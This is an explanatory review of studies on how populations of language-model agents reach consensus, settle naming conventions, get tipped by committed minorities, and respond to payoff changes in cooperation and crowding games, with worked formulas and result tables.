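Agents that can express degrees of opinion may change their views more smoothly. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) connected 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in networks and had them exchange written messages for 80 rounds on topics such as bitcoin and veganism. Another model scored each message from "against" to "for", and the researchers converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

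The time the agents took to halve their disagreement closely matched the DeGroot model, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' opinions. In the model, disagreement shrinks by a constant proportion each round. If ℓ is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of weights, disagreement halves every ln 2/(−ln ℓ) rounds, which is 3.1 rounds for ℓ = 0.8 and 6.6 for ℓ = 0.9. Better-connected networks have a smaller ℓ. In the bitcoin runs, the standard deviation of the agents' opinions fell from about 0.4 to about 0.1.

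The DeGroot model, in which the final opinion is an average of the starting ones with more weight on central agents, failed to predict where the agents ended up. It predicted the right category of final opinion (for, neutral or against) 32% of the time, no better than guessing. Populations that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while those that began against it tended to stay against it. The agents showed the opposite bias on veganism, tending to favour it.

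These agents differ from De Marzo's in how little their end point depended on where they started. The two-option model predicts this when the bias is too strong for a second attractor, as with renewable energy. The gradual decay doesn't by itself distinguish the two groups, because small disturbances near an attractor in that model also die away exponentially.

The set-up also encouraged gradual change. Each agent saw its own previous message, and in the main experiments the prompt told it to give that message 60% or 80% of the weight, which was in effect an instruction to average. When the researchers removed the stated weights, the final standard deviation doubled from 0.083 to 0.165. V therefore rose from about 0.007 to about 0.027, still far below the 0.25 of a population split between the two extremes.

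### Whether the network decides the outcome

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) argues that network structure has almost no influence on where a population ends up. Dhayalkar told eight small models that they had already given a certain probability for a claim, showed them one peer's probability, and measured their revised answer. In 22% to 68% of cases, depending on the model, the new answer lay outside the range between those two probabilities. Models drift even when they receive no message, but after correcting for this drift, the share was still 4% to 38%. In 5% to 24% of the cases with a clear disagreement, the agent moved away from its peer, which no form of averaging can produce.

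Dhayalkar turned each model's measured responses into a rule and simulated 10,000 agents following it. The network's connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. The model's own drift mattered far more, because a slight shift in each exchange adds up over many rounds. For four of the eight models, the simulated population ended up believing common falsehoods, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. Peers' wording also affected the final average, which for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.30 when peers sounded assertive and 0.61 when they hedged.

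He also ran real populations of 12 agents. For false claims, changing the network moved the final average by at most 0.11 for any given model, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

Stubborn agents had a different effect in Dhayalkar's experiment than in De Marzo's. When they made up 10% of the population, they shifted the average by at most 0.15 but often prevented agreement. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. Each of Dhayalkar's agents heard from one random neighbour per round, so it never saw a majority and heard from a stubborn agent only about once in ten rounds. De Marzo's formula also puts the tipping point above 10% for most values of β, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

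Dhayalkar varied how densely agents were connected, but not whether agents who agreed were neighbours. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) varied the latter in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*. They had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. On a seven-point scale, half the agents began at strongly agree and half at strongly disagree, and each debate could move an agent by one point.

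With Llama 3.2 3B, the population moved towards agreement when the two camps were well mixed. When agents were linked only to their own camp, extreme opinions declined slowly and several opinions survived. Separating the camps can therefore preserve a range of opinions, at least for the 100 rounds of this experiment. Gemma 3 4B agents stayed split half and half in every network because they almost never changed opinion.

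When Cau and colleagues told each agent how its neighbours' opinions were distributed, Gemma populations in well-mixed networks lost much of their disagreement. Without this information, their disagreement could persist indefinitely.

Agents that could see the majority didn't always follow it. When only 10 of 100 Llama agents began by agreeing, and all could see their neighbours' opinions, agreement still became the dominant view in every network except the fully separated one. The model's bias towards the positive answer was strong enough to overcome a nine-to-one majority. De Marzo and colleagues measured the same two opposing effects, but found that conformity outweighed bias.

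### A mixture that lasts

A population can also settle into a stable mixture of answers. In *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI*, Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow (2026) model agents that answer a shared question using private evidence and one another's responses. Each agent is correct, uncertain or wrong, and moves between these states with probabilities that depend on how many others are in each. They prove that, under certain conditions, the mix of states in a large population has a single resting point, which it reaches from any starting mix.

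The first condition is that every transition, including one from correct to wrong, has a probability of at least ε. Each of the three answers then keeps at least a share ε of the population at the resting point. The second condition limits how strongly the agents influence one another by requiring L to be less than 3ε, where L measures how much an agent's transition probabilities change as the population's shares change.

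This limit is strict for reliable agents. If an agent with the correct answer switches to a wrong one only 1% of the time, L must be below 0.03, so even if the whole population went from correct to wrong, no transition probability could change by more than three percentage points. In the two-option model L is β, and the condition relaxes to β < 1 because the agents there keep no memory of their own state. The single mixed state therefore follows from assuming weak influence, an assumption that most of De Marzo's stuck populations would violate. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a population that breaks them may still have only one resting point.

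The share of agents choosing each option stays constant while individual agents keep switching, as in a two-option population with β below 1. Private evidence could add longer-lasting differences between agents, since each agent's own evidence stays in its prompt throughout.

*One Axis, No Brake* (2026) models question answering with stronger influence, where agents adopt the answer that most of their neighbours give, weighted by confidence. A mixture of right and wrong answers is unstable, so the group moves towards one or the other depending on which side of a dividing point it starts. The model accounts for how many wrong agents share the same answer, since scattered errors can't form a rival majority. In experiments that combined three different language models, the group's accuracy was 0.60 to 0.66 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, while its best member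 scored 0.71 to 0.77 alone.

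## How chance and small biases settle a shared convention

De Marzo's agents read everyone's opinion before choosing. Populations also lose their diversity when agents meet one partner at a time and can't see which opinion the majority holds. Researchers use the naming game to study how this happens. In this game, agents meet in random pairs and propose names for the same object.

*Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic Naming Game, in which each agent keeps a list of words. When two agents meet, the speaker says one word from its list. If the listener already has that word, both agents delete all their other words. If not, the listener adds it. A population of N agents settles on a single word after a number of meetings that grows as N^(3/2). Most language model versions replace the list with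 a written record of the agent's recent meetings.

Some studies reward agents for matching and others don't. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, told agents that they would gain 100 points for a match and lose 50 for a mismatch. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, used the same scoring. Neither study gave extra points for choosing a particular name or for agreement across the whole population. Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, and De Nobili and colleagues offered no reward.

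### How sampling breaks a tie

In Tanaka's model, each agent holds a probability for every label. Each interaction pairs a random speaker with a random listener and has two steps:

1. The speaker draws m labels from its own probabilities and sends them. (Here m is the number of labels in a message, not the size of a majority as in the two-option model.)
2. The listener moves a fraction α of the way from its own probabilities, x, towards the proportions in the message, y.

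The listener's new probabilities are

x′ = (1 − α)x + αy

Suppose every agent gives labels A and B a probability of 50% each, with m = 1 and α = 0.2. If the speaker happens to say A, the listener's probability of A rises to 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. When that listener later speaks, it says A 60% of the time, so one arbitrary choice makes further choices of A more likely.

The tie breaks because agents send samples of their beliefs rather than their whole distributions. If they sent whole distributions, agents that started with different beliefs would average them, as in the DeGroot model, but a population in which everyone started at 50–50 would stay there, because each listener would receive the same distribution it already held.

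On average, speakers say A as often as the population's beliefs imply, so the expected share of A stays constant. This corresponds to β = 1 in the two-option model, the borderline at which a disturbance neither dies out nor grows. Nothing pulls the population back to an even split, so the actual share drifts until one label disappears. Tanaka proves this for α = 1, where each listener copies what it hears, and finds the same behaviour in simulations with smaller α.

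Tanaka measures disagreement by adding up the squared distances between each agent's probabilities and the population's average. We call this sum D to distinguish it from goal dispersion. D is zero at the start, when all agents hold the same 50–50 belief, and close to zero again once they agree. If we code A as 1 and B as 0, the V of their choices falls from 0.25 to 0 over the same period. So a population can lose all the diversity in its choices even though its agents never differed much in their beliefs.

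### How long agreement takes

To follow a population's progress, Tanaka squares the average probability of each label and adds the squares. This sum, U, is 1/K when K labels are equally likely and 1 when everyone agrees. While the agents hold similar beliefs, each interaction raises U on average by about

α²(1 − U)/(mN²)

One message shifts the population's average by an amount proportional to α/N, and the spread of a random walk, measured as a variance, grows with the square of its steps. Drawing m labels makes a message less random and divides the growth by m. The number of interactions needed for agreement is therefore proportional to

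mN²/α²

For 24 agents with α = 0.2 and m = 1, this is 576/0.04 = 14,400 interactions, or 600 rounds of 24 interactions each. Doubling the population quadruples the number of interactions, and doubling α cuts it to a quarter.

### When a small bias beats chance

Tanaka then adds a bias h, which multiplies a speaker's odds of saying A by e^h. (This is a different scale from the earlier h, which compared a leaning with the pull of the majority.) With h = 0.01, an undecided speaker says A 50.25% of the time. The probability that an undecided population settles on A is about

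1/(1 + e^(−mNh/α))

Bias and chance are about equally important at the crossover size

N = α/(m|h|)

With α = 0.2, m = 1 and h = 0.01, the crossover is at 0.2/0.01 = 20 agents.

| Agents | mNh/α | Runs won by the favoured label |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 20 | 1 | 73% |
| 100 | 5 | 99% |
| 800 | 40 | almost 100% |

Chance matters less in a large population, because random choices largely cancel out while the bias always pushes in the same direction. Longer messages also reduce the role of chance. A higher α increases the role of chance, because the bias moves the average in proportion to α while the random variance grows with α².

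In this model, V collapses with or without a bias, and the bias h affects only which label wins. Over many runs, A's share of wins rises smoothly with h, but over a narrower range of h in larger populations. With 8 agents, the share rises from 10% to 90% as h goes from −0.055 to 0.055. With 800 agents, that range is a hundredth as wide, so an experiment that changed h in steps of 0.01 would show a jump.

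### Tests without a reward

Tanaka had populations of 2 to 32 agents, running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, name one object by choosing among three meaningless five-character labels. Each agent's prompt listed up to ten labels it had recently heard. In both models, the early rate of polarisation fell roughly as 1/N², where N is the number of agents, and the number of interactions before agreement grew roughly as N². When four GPT-4o agents chose among ten labels, the rate of polarisation fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of labels sent per message.

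The timings for large populations are less reliable. Tanaka ran five trials for each model and size, stopped them after 30N interactions, and timed only those in which the agents had agreed by then. For 32 agents, the formula gives about 1,900 interactions even at α = 1, but the trials stopped at 960. Tanaka notes that agents with a high α agree sooner than the formula suggests, which narrows the gap, but the average would still leave out any trials that needed more time.

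GPT-4o agents also chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but "Cat" won consistently with 800, even though no reward favored it.

De Nobili and colleagues kept the classic word lists but let a language model decide whether the listener recognised a word. Groups of 150 agents running on Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B settled on one word at every sampling temperature. Phi-3 14B agents at a temperature of 0.05 had not agreed after 175,000 interactions, and each held more than 30 words. At a temperature of 2, they agreed within roughly 10,000 interactions. More randomness can speed up the loss of diversity, and a population that looks permanently mixed may just be converging slowly.

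The prompt may partly explain this result. It asked, "Do we add w to the list?", but the software treated "yes" as recognition of w and deleted the agent's other words, which is nearly the opposite of adding a word to a list.

### How rewarded agents agree

Ashery and colleagues gave groups of 24 agents ten letters to choose from and a memory of their last five meetings. Groups running on each of four models settled on a single letter, by round 15 for every model except Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents took about the same number of rounds. Tanaka's formula predicts that the number of rounds grows in proportion to group size, so these agents must have done more than repeat letters in proportion to how often they heard them.

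In a game with only two letters, Q and M, a Llama 3.1 70B agent kept the same letter 99% of the time after a match in its first meeting. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97% of the time.

Both letters earned the same reward, but M became the convention in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. None of the models significantly favoured either letter in its first choice. Claude's result could be luck, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the other three.

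Ashery and colleagues trace the bias to how agents respond to mixed experience. After playing M and then Q, with a mismatch both times, a Llama 3.1 agent chose M next in 85% of cases. After playing Q and then M, also with two mismatches, it chose Q in only 45%. Overall, agents chose M 56% of the time by their third meeting, and later meetings reinforced that lead.

An initial leaning too small to detect could also contribute. Llama 3.1 picked M first in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not significantly different from half. In Tanaka's model with 24 agents and α = 0.2, an option favored by that much would win about 98% of runs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3 picked M slightly less than half the time on its own and M still won every run.

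Some populations have hardly any diversity to lose. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar game with twelve open-weight models. Six reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which his software could detect one. He kept detailed records for five of these six, and in all five the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions.

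All the agents had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, the five models still converged, but took 75 to 129 interactions. He concludes that the copies shared a preference for particular names and that the common order had hidden the negotiation they still needed. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the letters for every agent at every meeting, so list order doesn't explain their results.

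### Group size and the winning word

To study larger groups, Flint and colleagues measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words for every possible memory of up to five meetings, 1,365 memories in all. They then simulated agents that drew their choices from these probabilities, and the simulations closely reproduced the behavior of populations of live models. They did this for four models and eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman".

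Interaction could strengthen an individual agent's preference, reverse it, or create one where there was none. For example, Llama 3.1 agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

The outcome was more predictable in larger populations. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", they settled on "African" in 60% of runs with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and practically all with 1,000. The population size beyond which the same word always won ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

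This looks like Tanaka's crossover, but the effect of chance shrinks more slowly as the population grows. Fitted to the result for 10 agents, his formula predicts that "White" would win about one run in 12,000 with 100 agents, but it won about one in 50. This is probably because rewarded agents amplify small leads, so the winner depends on which word gets ahead early, and random early leads shrink only as 1/√N. A bell-curve calculation based on this idea, fitted to the same result, gives one run in 30.

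The time to agreement also suggests amplification. Flint and colleagues found that the most common number of rounds needed to reach agreement grew with the logarithm of N, whereas in Tanaka's model without bias it grows in proportion to N.

### Two possible conventions, or none

Flint and colleagues also wrote a mean-field model for very large populations, where chance no longer matters. It tracks the share x_k of agents that have each possible memory k:

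dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼP_k(i, j)

P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term subtracts agents with memory k as they meet others, and the second adds agents who have memory k after a meeting. Full agreement on either word, once reached, persists as long as agents who remember only that word keep choosing it.

A population at a resting point does not always return to it after a small disturbance. In the preprint of the same paper, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) list whether each agreement is stable. Both possible agreements were stable in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, including all 22 for GPT-4o and Phi-4 but only two of the eleven for Llama 3.1.

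Those 32 cases are bistable, meaning that either word would last once established. Agents with empty memories start in the basin of attraction of one word, so a large population that forms from scratch always reaches that word. Observing only such populations would not reveal that the other word is also stable.

Llama 3.1 populations sometimes kept using both words in a pair. With "less" and "more", agreement on either word was unstable, so a few deviations were enough to draw a population away from it. With "old" and "young", agreement on one word was unstable and agreement on the other was borderline. Small groups could still settle on one word from these pairs, but large groups did so less often. Some small Qwen groups also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife", though large groups always agreed.

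V stays above zero in these mixed populations, but the agents differ only in their memories of their last five meetings, not in any lasting goal.

Limiting who can meet whom changes some of these outcomes. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed the same simulated agents on networks. Agents with four fixed partners took up to 12 times as long to agree as agents that could meet anyone. In 40 of the 42 combinations that always reached agreement, the same option usually won on every network. The two exceptions were GPT-4o pairs. In one, "she" beat "he" when agents could meet anyone, but "he" usually won when each agent had four partners. Sparse networks also restored agreement on one of the two pairs that had left large Llama populations mixed.

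### Overturning an established convention

Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly a settled population held its convention by adding committed agents that, like De Marzo's stubborn ones, never changed their choice. These agents always chose the other letter. When there were enough of them, the whole population switched to that letter. With fewer, most of the other agents kept the old one.

| Model | Agents in the population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
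|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

When overturning a convention required committed agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population. M usually won when populations started from scratch, and in three of the models it was also harder to overturn than Q. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, so agreement on Q was not stable for them. Claude populations needed five committed agents to switch in either direction, which is consistent with the evidence for a preference for M being weak in Claude. For every model except Llama 3, the researchers counted only switches within 30 rounds, so a smaller minority might succeed with more time.

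In an experiment with people, a minority had to make up about 25% of the group to overturn a convention. Bin Tareaf tested minorities of 10% to 40% and found that 20% was enough for two of his models, while five needed 30% or more. In two others, no minority he tried overturned the convention.

Committed agents' positions in a network can matter more than their number. On the most uneven network that Passaro and colleagues tested, the median critical share was 3% when the committed agents had the most connections, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. For most models, networked populations were also easier to tip than those in which any two agents could meet.

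### Inferring why a population chose a goal

The labels in these games were equally good, but nearly every population settled on one. So if all the agents in a population pursue the same goal, that alone doesn't show that incentives or reasoning selected it. Payment for matching can explain why agents agree, but not what they agree on. Tanaka's agents agreed without any payment.

Repeating the run with new seeds helps to detect chance, since incentives alone can't explain a winner that changes from run to run. But a goal that wins every time may do so because of a tiny bias. With 1,000 agents, α = 0.2 and m = 1, Tanaka's crossover is at h = 0.0002, which makes an undecided speaker choose the favoured label 50.005% of the time. Detecting that bias by questioning one agent would take more than 100 million answers.

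A difference in pay between two goals could act as a bias in the same way. It might decide which goal a large population settles on, even if it is too small to change the goal of one that has already settled. To test whether the difference in pay determined the outcome, a researcher could swap the payments for the two goals, start new populations with empty memories, and see whether the winning goal changes too.

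## Experiments that change what agents are paid

Changing agents' payoffs is the direct way to test whether payoffs determine which goal a population pursues. Most researchers who have tried this with language models used games in which an agent's own gain conflicts with the group's, and recorded whether agents cooperated. Their results are evidence about goals only to the extent that choosing to cooperate reflects a goal.

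### Multiplying every payment

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. A player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) stated the outcomes as penalties. Two cooperators got 2 each, and two defectors got 6 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator got 10. The researchers then multiplied all the penalties by each of ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. For each model and multiplier, 200 pairs of agents running on that model played ten rounds. The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative.

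| Multiplier | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 27 | 44 | 82 | 63 | 81 | 91 | 86 | 88 | 65 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44 | 54 | 64 | 60 | 58 | 64 | 68 | 63 | 66 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79 | 69 | 87 | 80 | 77 | 71 | 70 | 75 | 73 | 68 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48 | 49 | 46 | 43 | 42 | 43 | 42 | 42 | 40 | 41 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 38 | 37 | 43 | 45 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 41 | 40 |

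Multiplying every penalty by the same number doesn't change which option is better, so an agent that always minimised its penalty would defect at every multiplier. An agent that made errors according to the logistic rule would cooperate less as the multiplier grew, because larger penalties have the same effect as a higher choice precision λ. With λ = 1 and a cooperating partner, it would cooperate in almost 50% of single choices at a multiplier of 0.01, 12% at 1 and practically none at 10.

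None of the five models behaved like this. Qwen came closest, falling from 48% to 41%, while Grok and GPT became more cooperative. The suggested test of multiplying payments by ten may therefore not reliably separate an imprecise agent from one that doesn't understand the payments, because the size of the printed numbers also changes behaviour for other reasons.

Grok's cooperation nearly doubled between multipliers of 0.1 and 0.25, and with English prompts it rose from 24% to 76%. It fell back at 0.5 and again at 100. Both dips are too large to be sampling noise, and neither a smooth curve nor a single jump would produce them. At 0.1 and below, none of the penalties in the prompt exceeded 1, so Grok may have reacted to small decimals. Han and colleagues say that their design can't establish a threshold or separate the effect of the numbers' size from the effect of how they are written.

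The averages also hide large changes. The prompt told half the agents "You are cooperative" and the other half "You are selfish". Between multipliers of 0.1 and 0.25, Claude's average cooperation rate hardly changed, but the rate rose from about 26% to 47% among "cooperative" agents and fell from about 50% to 27% among "selfish" ones. Qwen's average stayed at about 44%, with rates of 7% among "cooperative" agents and 80% among "selfish" ones. The researchers suspect that, because the prompt described a criminal interrogation, Qwen took "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the interrogators.

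These results show how pairs respond and, to a large extent, how single agents do. On the first move, before an agent had seen anything of its partner, cooperation in Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a sixth model that the researchers tested, varied 3.7 times as much across multipliers as it did later. In Qwen, it varied less than half as much on the first move as it did later. After the first move, in all five models in the table, an agent's choice depended more on its own previous choice than on its partner's. Han and colleagues never changed the penalties during a game, so they couldn't test whether this habit delays a response to new payoffs.

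### Making cooperation cheaper

In a public-goods game, players can pay into a common pot, which the organiser multiplies and shares out equally. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) had groups of three agents play ten rounds, and each agent could contribute 10 or nothing in each round. They multiplied the pot by 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9, and ran the game on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large.

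With a multiplier r, a contribution of 10 returns 10r/3 to the agent that made it. The agent therefore loses a net 6.33 at r = 1.1, 3.33 at r = 2.0 and 0.33 at r = 2.9, while the group gains 1, 10 and 19. As *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) explains, contributing nothing is the equilibrium as long as the multiplier is smaller than the number of players. Three agents that cared only about their own pay and made no errors would contribute nothing when r was below 3 and everything when it was above 3. Since an agent's loss from contributing doesn't depend on what the others do, this jump would happen even if the agents had no influence on each other.

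Contributions rose with the multiplier for all three models, in English and in Vietnamese. Imprecise agents would produce this pattern, and so would agents that put some value on the group's gain. For imprecise agents with λ = 0.5, for example, the logistic rule gives contribution rates of 4%, 16% and 46%. Three multipliers, all below 3, can't show whether contributions rose gradually or jumped at some point, and each curve averages only six to ten runs.

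Within each game, contributions tended to fall and the agents' choices became more alike. By the tenth round, the three Mistral agents almost always made the same choice. Groups with a cooperative persona stayed divided for longer than groups with a selfish one, whose members soon all contributed almost nothing.

Huynh and colleagues also ran the prisoner's dilemma with the penalties multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10. GPT-4o defected more when the penalties were small, and Mistral defected more when they were large. When the game was in Vietnamese and used the smallest multiplier, Claude seemed to maximise its penalties by mistake.

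Punishment can also make cooperation more profitable. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a stage to the public-goods game in which players could pay to penalise others. This raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but lowered those of language models of several sizes by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Renaming the penalty a "fee" or a "deduction" made no difference. The models often punished the most conspicuous contributor, so the punishment can't have given agents much reason to contribute. The experiment compared only games with and without punishment, so it doesn't show how contributions vary with the strength of the incentive.

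### A threshold in the resource

Common-resource games have a stock, such as fish in a lake, that regrows between harvests. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, built one for ten agents that could harvest, punish one another at a cost and learn from more successful peers. They varied penalty strength and regrowth rate only in simulations with rule-based agents, which follow programmed formulas. Cooperation faded when they switched punishment off in round 15 of one such simulation. They compared language models under just four conditions, each pairing a rich or scarce resource with an altruistic or selfish start.

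In these games the outcome can change suddenly even if the agents change gradually. In Gupta and colleagues' model, a stock R⁺ left after a harvest grows by rR⁺(1 − R⁺/K), where K is the most the environment can hold and r is now the growth rate. If the agents together take a share H of the stock each round, the amount left after each harvest settles at

R⁺/K = 1 − H/[r(1 − H)]

In the common-resource game of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), with a growth rate of r = 0.5, the stock settles at 50% of capacity if the agents take 20% of it each round, and at 14% if they take 30%. If they take a third or more, it dwindles to nothing. A single round in which everyone takes the maximum from a full stock empties it immediately. Becoming more restrained afterwards doesn't bring the resource back, which could look like hysteresis in the agents' goals.

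### What the sweeps can show

Of these experiments, only the one by Han and colleagues tested enough levels to trace a curve, and its multipliers never changed which option was better. The public-goods experiment changed the relative pay but tested only three levels. Qian tested nine conditions, but none in which the two payments were nearly equal. None of these researchers raised the pay of one option in small steps until it exceeded the other's, so how a population of language models responds to that remains untested.

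### Payoffs that fall with crowding

In the games of the preceding sections, agents gained by matching one another or just tended to follow others. Many real payoffs instead fall as more people make the same choice. Traffic slows as more drivers take the same road, and sellers earn less as more of them enter a market niche.

Suppose 20 agents choose between two options. Option A pays 10 − n, where n is the number of agents that choose it, and option B pays 6 minus the number that choose B. If n agents are on A, then 20 − n are on B, and the two pay the same when

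10 − n = 6 − (20 − n)

which gives n = 12. Twelve agents choose A, eight choose B, and every agent earns −2. An agent that moved from A to B would be the ninth there and earn −3, and one that moved from B to A would be the thirteenth and also earn −3. Nobody gains by moving alone, so the split is a Nash equilibrium.

Without crowding, A would pay 10 and B would pay 6, and twenty precise agents would all choose A. With crowding, greater precision brings the population closer to the 12–8 split. In the two-option model, A's advantage with crowding is 4 − 20m, where m is the share on A minus the share on B. The value of matching, J, is therefore −20, and conformity strength β is negative, so there is only one resting state for each level of pay. If agents choose at random, an average of ten choose A. The average rises to 11 at λ = 0.1 and 11.8 at λ = 1, and reaches 12 when agents make no errors.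 At 12, with A coded as +1 and B as −1, V is 0.96, close to its maximum of 1.

Changes in pay move this split gradually. If A pays a − n and B pays b minus its own number, the equilibrium for N agents is

n = (N + a − b)/2

Raising A's starting pay from 10 to 12 moves one agent, leaving 13 on A and 7 elsewhere. After that move, crowding on A cancels the extra pay, so the other agents have no reason to follow. A's starting pay would have to rise to 25 before all 20 agents would choose it.

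Crowding keeps the agents spread across both options only if it lowers pay enough to offset the difference between the options. If each agent on an option lowered that option's pay by 0.1 instead of 1, A would pay 8 with all 20 agents on it, while an agent alone on B would earn 5.9. All the agents would choose A, and V would be zero. With 20 agents and a difference of 4, each agent must lower the pay by more than about 0.21 for the agents to stay spread out.

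A toll can use the same mechanism. The 2025 paper *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large Populations With First-Order Payoff Modifications* gives a theoretical example with three routes, in which half the drivers take the middle one. It then adds a toll that grows with traffic on that route. With a toll of strength k, the middle route's share of drivers is 1/(2 + k), which falls from 50% without a toll to 33% at k = 1 and 10% at k = 8.

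### When everyone moves at once

The 12–8 split can fail even though no agent would gain by leaving it, because the payments don't determine which 12 agents choose A, and there are 125,970 ways to pick them. Suppose that 13 agents are on A and every agent can see that B now pays more. The population returns to equilibrium if one of them moves, but if all 13 move together, all 20 agents end up on B and earn −14, and in the next round they all switch back to A. If they keep switching together, V is zero in every round, although the average over rounds is ten agents on each option.

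In the two-option model, agents who all respond at once to the last round start to overshoot in this way when their precision exceeds about λ = 0.1. Agents this precise therefore stay spread out only if something stops them from moving together, such as taking turns, staying put out of habit or drawing lots.

Language models do overshoot the equilibrium. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose between two routes for 40 rounds. A route with n agents cost each of them 10n + 210, so in equilibrium half the agents take each route. The average split was close to even in most versions of the experiment, but in one example the right-hand route had 13 agents in the first round, one in the second and 14 in the third. The emptier route had about 15% of the agents on average when they read a full transcript of their past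 rounds, and about 40% when they read a short summary instead.

The researchers then added a third route that combined the halves of the other two whose cost rises with crowding and skipped the halves with a fixed cost of 210. Even with all 18 agents on it, each crowded half costs only 180, so the new route is cheaper whatever the others do. In equilibrium, everyone takes it at a cost of 360 each, compared with 300 before. So crowding costs alone don't guarantee that agents spread out. How closely the agents approached this equilibrium again depended on what they read. An average of 17.7 took the new route when they saw a summary of how much better they could have done in each round, but only 4.7 did when they saw a full transcript with everyone's choices and their own payoffs.

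In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) tested the Minority Game, in which agents on the less popular of two sides gain 1 and the others lose 1. Eleven agents chose at the same time, after reading which side had won each of the last three rounds. At best, five win and six lose, an average loss of 0.09 per agent. Agents that flipped coins would lose about 0.25. Groups of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agents lost 0.26. Groups of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.40, because copies that read the same history tended to pick the same side. But the Pro agents didn't collapse onto one option. If both sides were equally popular over time, the reported swings in how the agents split imply an average V of about 0.76, compared with 0.91 for coin flips.

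Giving each agent a private random number might have helped the agents choose differently from one another. In groups with six Pro agents, the correlation between their choices fell from 0.25 to 0.09, but they still did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. Most of the Pro agents ignored the number. Only 58% of their choices matched the rule of picking A when the number was below one half, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

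Chong and colleagues also derived a threshold in the make-up of the population. Suppose that each weaker agent leans towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability q. The stronger agents win until their share of the population reaches

f\* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1)

When the stronger agents' share of the population exceeds a threshold, f\*, they form the crowd themselves and do worse than the weaker agents. In an infinite population their advantage reverses abruptly at f\*, but in a group of 11 chance makes the change gradual. The estimates for the two Gemini models put f\* at 0.14. In the experiment, a single Pro agent did better than its weaker rivals by 0.11 per round, two or three had no advantage, and six did worse by 0.33. This was a pilot with one to three runs per condition, and six Pro agents would show a similar reversal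 if they shared any rule at all.

### The El Farol bar

Crowding sometimes lowers payoffs suddenly, once attendance passes a threshold. In the El Farol bar problem, people enjoy going to a bar only if it isn't too full. Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos (2026), in *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design*, write the payoff as U for going when at most L people attend, −C for going when more do, and 0 for staying at home. In this purely theoretical paper, they propose that the bar could control attendance through its prices.

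With this payoff, raising the price can reduce attendance suddenly or gradually, depending on how people decide. If the same L people go each time, attendance stays at L until the price p exceeds U, and then nobody goes. If everyone goes at random with the same probability, they are indifferent between going and staying home when the chance of finding room is (C + p)/(U + C). For 20 people, room for 12 and U = C = 1, average attendance then falls from about 12.1 when entry is free to 10.6 at a price of 0.5.

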